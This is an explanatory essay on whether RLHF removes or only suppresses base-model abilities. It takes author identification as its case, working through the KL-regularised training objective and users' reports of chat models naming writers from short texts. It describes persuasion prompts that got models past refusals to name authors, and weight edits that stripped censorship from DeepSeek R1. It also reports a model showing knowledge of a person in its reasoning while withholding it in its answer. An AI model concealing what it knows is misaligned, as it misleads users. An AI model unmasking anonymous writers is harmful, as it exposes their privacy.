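# Does RLHF remove what a base model can do? Author identification and other latent capabilities after fine-tuning

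## What fine-tuning does, and what it would mean to lose a capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. Companies apply it, along with related methods, to a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of text (a word or a piece of one). The result is a tuned model, usually a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant is far easier to use than the base model, but some abilities that people have seen in base models look weaker or absent in the assistants built from them. The training may have destroyed those abilities, damaged them, or left them in place and stopped the model from showing them.

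Users of GPT-4's base version reported that it could name a well-known pseudonymous writer from an unsigned comment, and at least some tuned models can also identify authors this way. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage about a television series. The model named her as the most likely author. She got the same answer in a private browser window, through the programming interface and on a friend's computer, so her account details do not explain it. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both prominent bloggers.

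We can't tell from those two wrong guesses alone why the models failed. The base models under ChatGPT and Gemini may never have learned Piper's style. They may have learned it and had that knowledge damaged by fine-tuning, or a different wording of the question might have produced the right name.

### Why a text predictor learns about authors

A model can learn to recognise writers as a by-product of pretraining, without being taught to. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose the next word is "whilst" and the model gave it 1 percent. If signs that the writer is British raise that to 4 percent, the penalty on that word falls by two bits. Small reductions like this recur across the training corpus, and training strengthens whatever produces them.

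*Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. Its title is the informal name for a model's ability to infer who wrote a text and in what circumstances. The post calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. That is probably too strong, since the last few words surely help more in predicting most tokens, but the argument only requires that knowing the author helps a little.

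Knowing a writer's name, though, lowers the model's penalty much less than knowing how the writer tends to continue. The name helps mainly where it is the next thing to predict, as in a byline, a signature, or a reply that addresses the commenter. So a model could learn a great deal about a writer's habits without ever connecting them to a name.

It therefore helps to distinguish attribute inference, which means working out facts about an author such as native language, education or profession, from author identification, which means naming the author. A model can infer attributes of a stranger, but to name an author it needs to have seen that person's writing with the name attached, either in training or in samples from each candidate that the tester puts in the prompt. Fine-tuning could easily affect the two abilities differently. For example, a company might train its assistant not to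 guess people's ethnicity without considering author identification.

*Truesight* outlines a test for each, though its author had run neither. In the identification test, the model picks from a closed set of candidates, so random guessing among four names would be right 25 percent of the time. The design calls for masking names and organisations, because a mention of the author's employer can let the model identify the author without recognising their style. It also separates recruited writers, whose texts were never in the training data, from public ones, and compares the model with older statistical methods that count function words and punctuation marks.

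### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the Llama model, also names Bush, but it adds only his dates in office and then stops.

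Turning a base model into an assistant begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue training the model to predict the next token, now on example dialogues with special markers where the user's and assistant's turns begin. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the best-known early example, from GPT-3. At this stage, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by contractors.

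Ouyang and colleagues next trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model was fitted so that the first answer's number minus the second's gives the log odds that a contractor prefers the first. A difference of 2 means a predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent of the time. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, so the training target was noisy.

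In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, which the next section gives as a formula, grows as the model moves away from the supervised model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents its answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

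This procedure doesn't check whether the model can still name an author. If contractors mark down guesses about a stranger's identity, the reward model learns to give such guesses low scores, and the tuned model stops making them. *Truesight* offers this as a possibility, without evidence that any company's raters behaved that way. Preference ratings also don't show what a model has lost. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though the smaller model is unlikely to have known more. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores drop on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they greatly reduced the drop by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

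Rafailov and colleagues also developed a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF, including the penalty. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

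Recipes have changed a lot since then. In late 2024 the Tülu 3 team added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers, for example to mathematics problems, without using a model of human preferences. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used roughly a million supervised examples, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 prompts for the checkable tasks. DeepSeek R1 gave reinforcement learning a larger role in 2025. Its developers started with more than 100,000 worked reasoning samples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores levelled off, fine-tuned on about 800,000 filtered samples, and finished with a round that combined checkable and preference rewards. In 2026 several companies train specialist copies of a model and then teach a single student to match them all on text that the student writes. Kimi K3 uses nine such specialists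 and DeepSeek V4 more than ten.

Human feedback plays a shrinking part in some fine-tuning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning and agent tasks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shift towards pipelines that combine the two methods in application papers from 2023 to 2025. People still use "RLHF" to mean all training after pretraining, and that is usually what they mean when they ask whether RLHF removes capabilities.

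The loose usage may lead people to blame the wrong stage of training. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of old skills correlated closely with how far a model had drifted from its starting point (R² = 0.96). Reinforcement learning caused less drift than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task, likely because it works on answers the model already gives with some probability, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text from elsewhere. These experiments did not test author identification, but if fine-tuning does break that skill, the example dialogues are at least as likely a cause as the human feedback.

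Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the common picture of fine-tuning as a removable filter over an untouched core. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. It can therefore damage that knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily do so, because a habit of refusing can also be stored in the weights and leave the rest intact. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation view, on which the base model sets most of the potential and later training draws it out, but he now expects this to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as much computing time as the pretraining of its base model, and post-training budgets have grown quickly since.

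### Telling a hidden skill from a lost one

A tuned model may fail to name the author of a comment for several reasons. It may lack the knowledge, either because the base model never had it or because fine-tuning removed it. It may have the knowledge but refuse to guess who wrote the text. Or the question may be in a form that the model handles badly.

People often overlook prompt format. Lambert notes that a poor one can lower a model's score from 60 percent to nearly zero. A base model asked "Who wrote this?" may continue with another question, but it is more likely to give a name if the text is followed by "Author:". A tuned model is trained with chat markers and may do worse without them. Giving both models the same prompt can therefore badly understate what one of them can do.

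Changing the prompt is therefore the easiest test. The tester can show a few solved examples, ask for a ranked list of guesses, or present the task as a text to complete. Drawing many answers also helps because, as Lin stresses, a single answer is only one sample from the model's learned distribution. If the model gives the right name a probability of 20 percent, ten independent answers will include it about 89 percent of the time.

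A forced-choice test goes further by offering four names and accepting no other answer, which rules out refusal. But picking one name from four is much easier than recalling one from thousands, so the score has to be compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The tester also needs to shuffle the names, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

Log-probabilities can show a leaning even when every written answer is a refusal. If a model gives 97 percent to "I can't tell", 2 percent to the true author, and 1 percent to the three other candidates together, its written answer at the usual settings will nearly always be the refusal. Yet among the four names, the true author holds two thirds of the probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares this kind of direct reading with prompts that ask the model for a judgement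 about language, and concludes that the prompts cannot replace it. Lambert observes that developers more often score base models by log-probability and tuned models by their written answers, so an apparent loss in published scores may come from a change of measuring method.

As a last resort, researchers can briefly retrain the model. If a few dozen examples bring the skill back, those examples are very unlikely to have taught it from scratch. The examples must involve different authors from those in the test, or the retraining simply teaches the model the answers. A later section covers these relearning tests.

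These tools let us define three possible outcomes. A capability is suppressed if the model does not show it by default but the right prompt brings it back at full strength. It is impaired if it is weaker than in the base model under every prompt tried, though still above chance. It is removed if it stays at chance under every method of eliciting it and relearning it takes as much training as learning it for the first time.

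The table gives invented scores for a test with four candidate authors. A model that never had the skill would need 10,000 training examples to reach 80 percent.

| Test | Suppressed | Impaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, log-probabilities | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tuned model, ordinary question, free to decline | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Tuned model, best prompt found | 79% | 50% | 26% |
| Tuned model, forced choice | 78% | 48% | 25% |
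| Tuned model, log-probabilities | 80% | 52% | 25% |
| Examples needed before the ordinary question scores 80% | 50 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

In ordinary use the three tuned models look the same. Suppression is the easiest to establish, because one prompt that restores the full score is enough. A finding of impairment is always provisional, because someone may later find a better prompt. Removal is harder still to establish, because it requires that every method tried has failed, and small samples make failure hard to confirm. With 200 test texts, the standard error around 25 percent is about 3 points, so a score of 28 percent isn't enough to tell whether any of the capability remains.

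Some results fit none of the columns. A model might stay at chance under every prompt and then recover fully after 50 examples, which means the model still had the skill but prompting could not elicit it. Averages can also mislead. A model that performs at full strength on half the authors and at chance on the rest scores about 52 percent, which looks like general impairment until someone breaks the results down by author.

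Lin describes political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that sits partly in its weights and partly in filters on the company's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app. Tests of the app alone therefore also test the filters. Because the weights are public, outside groups could work on the model directly. Some fine-tuned it on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and it then answered them, but the new training may have supplied the knowledge. Others edited or compressed the weights to remove the parameters most closely tied to censorship, and they too reported a model that answered without refusing and largely kept its benchmark scores. This is better evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed, because removing parameters is unlikely to add historical knowledge to a model.

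## What the mathematics of RLHF predicts

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is a maximisation problem with an exact mathematical solution. We can use it to predict what perfect training would do to a skill such as author identification, which makes it easier to recognise damage in a real model.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training looks for a model that scores well with the reward model and stays close to where it started. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

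E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model π gives that answer to that prompt. The reward model's score for the answer is r(x,y), and E[r(x,y)] is the average score over the answers that π gives. The starting model is π_base. In practice it has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so it isn't quite a base model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one:

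KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. The number β, which is greater than zero, controls how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to that point, even when moving further would earn more reward.

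Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak's blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example adapted from Khalifa and colleagues, in which a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up repeating the word as often as it could, though one mention would have earned the same reward.

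With the penalty, the solution is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes three steps. First, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it, which gives r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). Next, put this expression in place of r(x,y) in the objective. The terms in π_base cancel, leaving

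β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so training can only affect the second part. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form, and *EXACT* (2026) gets the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

Perfect training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding one unit to r/β makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' theorem, with the starting model as the prior belief, the reward as the evidence and the tuned model as the updated belief. They also note that drawing answers from the starting model and discarding the unacceptable ones can approximate such a distribution without training.

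### A worked example

Suppose someone gives the starting model an unsigned text and asks who wrote it. The model gives the right name with probability 0.92, gives a wrong name with probability 0.06, and declines with probability 0.02. The 0.92 comes from a real test described in the next section, and the other two figures are invented. Suppose also that the raters dislike guesses about identity, so any name, right or wrong, scores 5 units of r/β lower than declining.

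Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, the weight of the right name falls from 0.92 to 0.0062 and the weight of the other names falls from 0.06 to 0.0004. The weight of declining stays at 0.02. The three weights add up to Z(x) = 0.0266, and dividing each by Z(x) gives probabilities of about 0.23 for the right name, 0.015 for the other names and 0.75 for declining. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

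| Penalty on every name, in units of r/β | Right name | Other names | Declining | Right name's share of all names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 94% |
| 3 | 67% | 4% | 29% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% | 75% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 94% |

The last column doesn't change because the penalty multiplies every name's probability by the same factor. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) state the general rule that the log odds between two answers shift by exactly the difference in their rewards divided by β, so two names with equal rewards keep their old odds.

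The same rule explains why a skill can seem to disappear suddenly. At the start, the right name is 46 times as likely as declining, and the natural logarithm of 46 is about 3.8. With a penalty of 3, the name is still the most common answer, but with a penalty of 5, declining is the most common by a wide margin. A modest change in the raters' instructions, or in β, could therefore switch a model's most common answer from the name to declining without affecting the information it holds about authors.

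A uniform penalty on guessing therefore leaves forced-choice accuracy unchanged. If a tester accepts only names as answers, the tuned model should do as well as the model it started from, however often it declines in ordinary use. If forced-choice accuracy drops, the penalty can't be the whole explanation, and the drop suggests impairment.

It is not proof, though, because the penalty may differ between names. If the right name loses 5 units and the wrong names only 2, the right name's share of all names falls from 94 to 43 percent, even though training has followed the formula exactly. This could happen if raters object more to a correct identification of a private person than to a wild guess. But the reward model could only learn this pattern if it could distinguish, at least roughly, the right name from the wrong ones. On most tasks, raters prefer correct answers to wrong ones, which would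 raise accuracy.

A multiple-choice test also changes the prompt, and the formula applies to each prompt separately. When the permitted answers are the letters A to D, the reward model is unlikely to score the correct letter below the others. Perfect training should then leave accuracy unchanged or raise it.

### Can RLHF only reweight?

The formula multiplies old probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, conclude from this that RLHF cannot extend what a base model can do. They count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. Training can then amplify only correct lines of reasoning that the base model already gives some probability. They offer this as an explanation for Yue and colleagues' experimental finding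 that the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning mostly lies within what their base models already produce.

The argument applies to losses as well as gains. For any finite reward, exp(r/β) is greater than zero, so an answer with some probability before training still has some afterwards. By Lv and colleagues' definition, then, RLHF that reached its optimum could never remove a capability. But the definition is a poor one, so this result doesn't settle the question.

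The definition excludes almost nothing. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every finite answer has a probability above zero in every model, unless the developers block certain tokens. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens gives any particular three-token name a probability of one in a thousand trillion, which is enough to give it the capacity to identify the author under this definition.

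In practice, an answer matters only if it turns up within a number of attempts that someone might actually make. Li and Liu call the set of such answers the accessible support. In their terms, behaviours in basins appear reliably under ordinary sampling, those in tails appear only after many draws, and those behind barriers require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea measurable by counting a question as within reach only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds some threshold. An answer whose probability is far below 1 in n will rarely appear in n attempts.

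In the last row of the table, for example, the penalty is 10 and the right name has a probability of 0.2 percent. A tester would need about 1,100 answers for a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 100 answers, the chance would be less than one in five. The skill would look lost to a tester who only sampled answers, even though the log-probabilities still put the right name far ahead of the other names.

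When the number of attempts is limited, training can help a model find some answers and prevent it from finding others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for the limit as β approaches zero. In that limit, the tuned model keeps only the strategies that training favoured, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. On a new problem, it is more likely than the base model to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts if many of those strategies work. If none of them work, it always fails, even on problems the base model can sometimes solve.

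Experiments have also found both losses and gains. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards failed on 175 questions that its base model had answered correctly, and correctly answered 48 that the base model had not. *KARL* (2026) reports a search agent that does better in two attempts than its base model does in sixteen. The reweighting argument doesn't predict either result, because the base model already gave every one of those answers some probability.

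### How real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the best distribution can be chosen separately for each prompt, from among all possible distributions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) states this assumption in its proofs. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and Korbak and colleagues note that the ideal distribution may be one that no setting of those weights can produce. In that case, training produces an approximation of it.

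Shared weights also let training on some prompts change the model's responses to others. Perhaps none of the prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning asked who wrote a text. The objective contains no reward or penalty for prompts outside the training set, so the formula makes no prediction about them. If the model then became worse at naming authors, that would be a side effect of training on other prompts. That training could make the model more cautious in general, or it could damage the knowledge the model uses to identify authors.

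Even on the prompts it uses, training rarely reaches the optimum. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimise approximations of the objective, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). Developers also stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. One commenter on Korbak's post wrote that developers could drop the penalty from the reward if PPO is well tuned, because PPO already limits the size of each step. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain some regularities of real training, such as the finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

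Stopping training early can change the ratios that the full solution preserves. Suppose a very simple model stores one score for each of the three outcomes in the worked example and applies a softmax. Plain policy-gradient training, which belongs to the same family of methods as PPO, changes each score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. The right name comes up about 15 times as often as the wrong ones, so its score falls about 15 times as fast. Without the KL penalty, the right name's share of all names drops from 94 to about 70 percent by the time the model declines 75 percent of the time. Adding the penalty and training for long enough would restore the 94 percent. A large network adjusts all its answers through the same weights, so the effect there could be much smaller or larger. Still, stopping partway could be enough to lower forced-choice accuracy on the training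 prompts, and the drop might not appear when the question is worded differently.

The penalty also gives rare skills little protection. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this form of the KL divergence penalises a model for giving answers that the starting model finds unlikely, but not for dropping answers that the starting model would have given. Suppose the starting model names the right author 2 percent of the time. If a tuned model never gives that name and spreads the 2 percent proportionally over the other answers, the divergence is only 0.02. If the starting model gave the name 92 percent of the time, the same omission would produce a divergence of about 2.5. At the exact optimum no answer disappears, but if a training run has lost a rare answer, the penalty does almost nothing to bring it back.

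Supervised fine-tuning, which comes earlier, has no comparable safeguard. Its objective rewards the model only for giving high probability to the example answers. If the contractors declined every question about authorship, the model could fit their examples perfectly by always declining, however it ranked the possible authors. Li and Liu show that one can still write the result in the same form as π* by choosing a reward that reproduces the examples. But this works for nearly any change in a model's answers, so we can't infer from it which skills survive.

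*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which studies how varied a model's answers are, offers a useful way to separate these causes. It divides the gap between a trained model and a human target into two parts. The first results from the objective and would remain even if training reached its optimum. The second results from limited data, limited networks and imperfect optimisation. The refusals in the worked example belong to the first part. A loss of accuracy among names would belong to the second, unless the reward treated right and wrong names differently.

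None of this determines where the network stores the knowledge. A model that matches π* must still compute something that distinguishes the right name from the wrong ones, because its probabilities depend on the difference. It could do this with the base model's circuits and a switch to refusal late in the network, or with circuits that training has extensively changed, and the output probabilities would be the same. Even if a model's probabilities no longer favour the right name, its internal activations may still carry information about the author.

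### Is alignment training a filter?

Taken literally, the formula describes a filter on the starting model's answers. Drawing answers from that model and keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β) gives exactly the distribution π*. In the worked example, this would mean keeping every refusal and about one in 150 of the answers that give a name.

Lin rejects the idea that fine-tuning adds a removable filter, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Lin adds that the base model was never neutral, because pretraining data already reflect the norms and omissions of their sources. On this view, people who believe in a removable filter will wrongly expect alignment to be reversible and to have no drawbacks.

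Lin's objection doesn't contradict the equation, because the equation relates the probabilities of two models and the objection concerns how the second model produces its probabilities. The objection does contradict the idea that the tuned network stores π_base intact and applies the exponential factor afterwards. The derivation doesn't support that idea either, since the two factors are separate only in the equation. Lin's warning about costs also conflicts with the assumption that training reaches π*, and the practical evidence about surrogates and early stopping favours Lin on that point.

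The claim about equal penalties still holds, however. Even with shared weights, a network could learn to decline without changing its ranking of names. The edited versions of DeepSeek R1 described earlier suggest that trained refusals can leave knowledge in place.

If training has reached the optimum, anyone with access to both models can recover exp(r/β), up to a constant, by dividing the tuned model's probability for each answer by the starting model's. DPO uses this relation to treat β times the logarithm of the ratio as the reward. For a closed model, outsiders have only the tuned probabilities, and often not even those, so they cannot distinguish a low reward for naming authors from poor knowledge of them.

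Lin proposes a test that compares behaviour with and without fine-tuning while keeping any external filters the same. For author identification under a uniform penalty, the formula predicts many more refusals after fine-tuning but no change in the proportion of names given that are correct.

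## Reports of models naming authors from their prose

The 92 percent in the worked example comes from a test by janus, a pseudonymous researcher who has experimented widely with base models. Janus gave the GPT-4 base model a comment of about 300 words by Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has published a lot online, much of it about AI. The model named Gwern with 92 percent confidence. This was one answer about one comment, so we can't infer from it how many of Gwern's comments the model would recognise, or how well it would do with other writers.

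The result startled several AI safety researchers. One of them, who writes as eggsyntax, was studying how well GPT-3.5 infers people's gender and education from dating profiles. In 2024, eggsyntax tried the same identification on the public chat model and easily got Gwern's name again. Eggsyntax concluded that such abilities were "not entirely RLHFed away, although they may be somewhat impaired".

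The test supports the first half of that sentence, because a model that had learned nothing about authors would almost never output one particular name from the many thousands in its training data. The second half is a conjecture, because eggsyntax gave no figure for the chat model to compare with the base model's 92 percent.

Gwern replied that he had never had difficulty getting ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, to identify him. Sometimes it refused to name anyone, but he could usually get it to do so. It also named Scott Alexander as the author of a recent Reddit comment, but gave a username for him that doesn't exist. Gwern had first suspected that ChatGPT was looking up comments, since OpenAI had a deal with Reddit. But a model that had found the comment, or memorised it in training, should have got the username right.

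He repeated the identification with GPT-4's base model. He pasted in one of his new comments, added a line with the date and the word "Author:", and let the model continue. It wrote "Gwern Branwen" or "gwern" without trouble.

### Ten assistants and a base model

Around the start of 2026, the pseudonymous science blogger Dynomight asked ten tuned models who wrote a post that was about to go online. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 answered correctly. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 named Scott Alexander. GLM 4.7 named Nate Soares, Qwen 3 named Dan Luu, and Gemini 3 named Dwarkesh Patel. These three people also write or broadcast about technology.

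A reader then gave the post to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, with "Author:" at the end. The model answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The extra letters appeared again when the reader sampled more answers, although the model also produced the blog's correct web address. Dynomight thought the spelling came from an old subscription form on the blog.

If so, the odd spelling is a clue to how the model learned the name. In a subscription form below a post, as in a byline, the name itself is the next thing to predict. A prompt that ends in "Author:" sets up much the same prediction, whereas in a chat window the name has to come in an assistant's reply to a question.

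The reader asked why chat models get worse at this, and wondered whether the assistant character might be bad at it. Dynomight could see why base models would be better at imitating a style, but was surprised that they would also be better at naming the author. Dynomight suggested telling the model to repeat the text exactly and then continue it, a trick that had improved chat models' chess. This would be easy to try on authorship, since a model that has just copied out a post can go on to write the byline.

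The test can't show that chat models get worse, which the reader's question assumes. None of the ten assistants was built from Llama 3.1 405B, the base model tested. Meta also made Llama 4 Maverick, but pretrained it separately. The base model also got a different prompt from the assistants. A fair test would give the post to Llama 3.1 405B and to an assistant built from it, such as Tülu 3 405B, and try both prompts on each.

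Another reader objected that Dynomight had asked each model only once, but Dynomight had run the question a second time, with a note that the author was not Scott Alexander. Claude Opus 4.5 was right again. Kimi K2, which had been right the first time, now answered only "A". The other models were wrong both times, and several still named Scott Alexander. Kimi K2 failed after a hint that only ruled out a wrong answer, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't identify an author.

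### Writers test Claude Opus 4.7

The reports became more common in April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Piper described trying five texts: the 125-word passage about a television series, a report on a pupil's progress, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

| Text by Piper | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
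| Draft about a television series | Kelsey Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Report on a pupil's progress | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K.J. Parker | No answer reported |
| College application essay | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | No answer reported |

She had never published film reviews, and a week earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had firmly attributed the review to the critic Elizabeth Sandifer. Both versions of Claude were fine-tuned, so having been fine-tuned can't explain why their answers differed. Someone who had tested only Opus 4.6 might have blamed RLHF for an error that the next release didn't make.

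This table is not a sound basis for ranking the three companies' models. The blogger Jeff Kaufman tried two paragraphs from an unpublished post and an email to the board of an organisation, and Opus 4.7 and the ChatGPT and Gemini models available at the time all named him each time. All three failed to identify him from four drafts of his 2003 college application, which ran from 332 to 602 words. Kaufman's explanation is that his style has changed more than Piper's. Her essay may also have been easier to identify because it describes competitive policy debate, which she has written about doing.

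The columnist Megan McArdle tested how few words Claude Opus 4.7 needed to identify her as the author, and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results. The model needed 1,441 words from the first chapter of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, and 1,132 from a more recent science fiction novel. For the eulogy she gave for her mother, with some of the more specific biographical details removed, it needed as few as 124, depending on the passage.

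The smallest number, 124 words, is the least informative because it is the best result from several attempts. If Claude had only a 10 percent chance of naming her from any one passage of that length, it would still have had a 79 percent chance of naming her at least once in 15 passages. A rate of 10 percent would be far above chance, so the eulogy is good evidence that the model can recognise her, but not that 124 words are usually enough.

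Some apparent identifications could come from information about the user that the app passes to the model. One reader who repeated Piper's experiment kept getting Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias, then realised that most of the guesses came from a long list of writers in his saved preferences. After he deleted the preferences, Claude named Piper every time. Private chat windows don't prevent this, because Claude still receives the user's saved instructions there. One user of a later model, Claude Fable 5, got a reply that mentioned he was writing from Warsaw. Testing through the API, as Piper also did, keeps out most of this information.

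### Reluctance to answer

Several of these writers had to persuade the model to give a name. Piper needed a longer prompt for the college essay because Claude tended to refuse to identify a college applicant. A commenter on the forum version of *Claude knows who you are* preempted a privacy objection by telling the model that the person asking was also the author. Opus 4.7 accepted this and gave the right name as its best guess, but it thought the author was more likely to be someone else. If the commenter had asked for a name only if the model was sure, it would probably have given none, despite having the same knowledge.

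That comment appeared under *Claude knows who you are*, a post by the programmer Patrick Stevens, who considers himself one of the most minor figures to have published anything on the internet. By his account, Claude says it doesn't know who he is, yet reliably names him from his writing. His sample describes a sweep in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and he thinks the training data might include three throwaway comments of his on the sport. He wrote the sample in April 2026 in a conversation with Claude, so it can't have been in the model's training data.

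In his prompt, he tries to persuade Claude by saying that it has shown impressive abilities in other experiments, that it has already identified this author from two or three paragraphs, and that another copy of Claude succeeded in a similar conversation. Some people who tried the prompt still had to use a turn to encourage the model to answer.

Such a prompt may overcome reluctance, but it also reveals that the author has published writing, runs experiments on language models and is recognisable to Claude, which shortens the list of candidates considerably. Stevens could not get his name from the introduction alone, but the introduction and the sample may still have narrowed the candidates together. Testing the sample without the introduction would have been a useful further check.

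The denial is harder to interpret than the identification. Claude's training may have made it cautious about claiming to know obscure people. Or Claude may be able to produce his name from his prose but recall very little about him when given only his name. Either way, his case seems unusual. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, how well it knew various writers. The model named the author of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it said it did not know at all.

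Users of Claude Fable 5 have seen it both show and deny knowledge of the same person. They mostly gave it a name and asked what it knew, the reverse of the usual test, in which a model names the author of a passage. Several little-known researchers found that it could describe their work. One of them noticed that the model sometimes showed in its written reasoning that it knew about him but declined to say so in its final answer. He had more success when he first proposed a guessing game and assured the model that mistakes were fine. Another user had to beg before it described his schooling, age and general philosophy.

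That is close to a direct observation of suppression, though it involves facts about people rather than authorship. Users disagreed about the cause. One had seen the phrase "private individual" in the model's reasoning and suspected training to protect people who aren't public figures. Another thought it more likely that training against made-up facts had gone too far and made the model less likely to state facts from memory. The second explanation would matter beyond privacy, because the same effect could hide any knowledge the model had learned only weakly.

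### Recognition by style or by subject

A model may name the right author because of a text's style or its subject. Piper concedes that her television passage is plainly the start of a political column, which reduces the number of likely authors. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Ben Werdmüller repeated her test with a few paragraphs of an essay, using an account not connected to him. Claude named him and cited the way the text treats the open social web as a movement. Werdmüller is one of the few people who write regularly on that theme.

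One reader of Stevens's post tested Claude on his own texts and had four successes and four failures. He thought the successes all rested on subjects that his public profiles also covered, while the texts on which Claude failed were in his usual cadence. The jiu-jitsu sample and another reader's report are evidence on the other side. That reader gave Opus 4.7 an unpublished story in a style unlike his public fiction. A language model had written about 40 percent of it, and Claude still named him on the first attempt. Neither his usual style nor a published copy can easily explain that, though recurring themes might.

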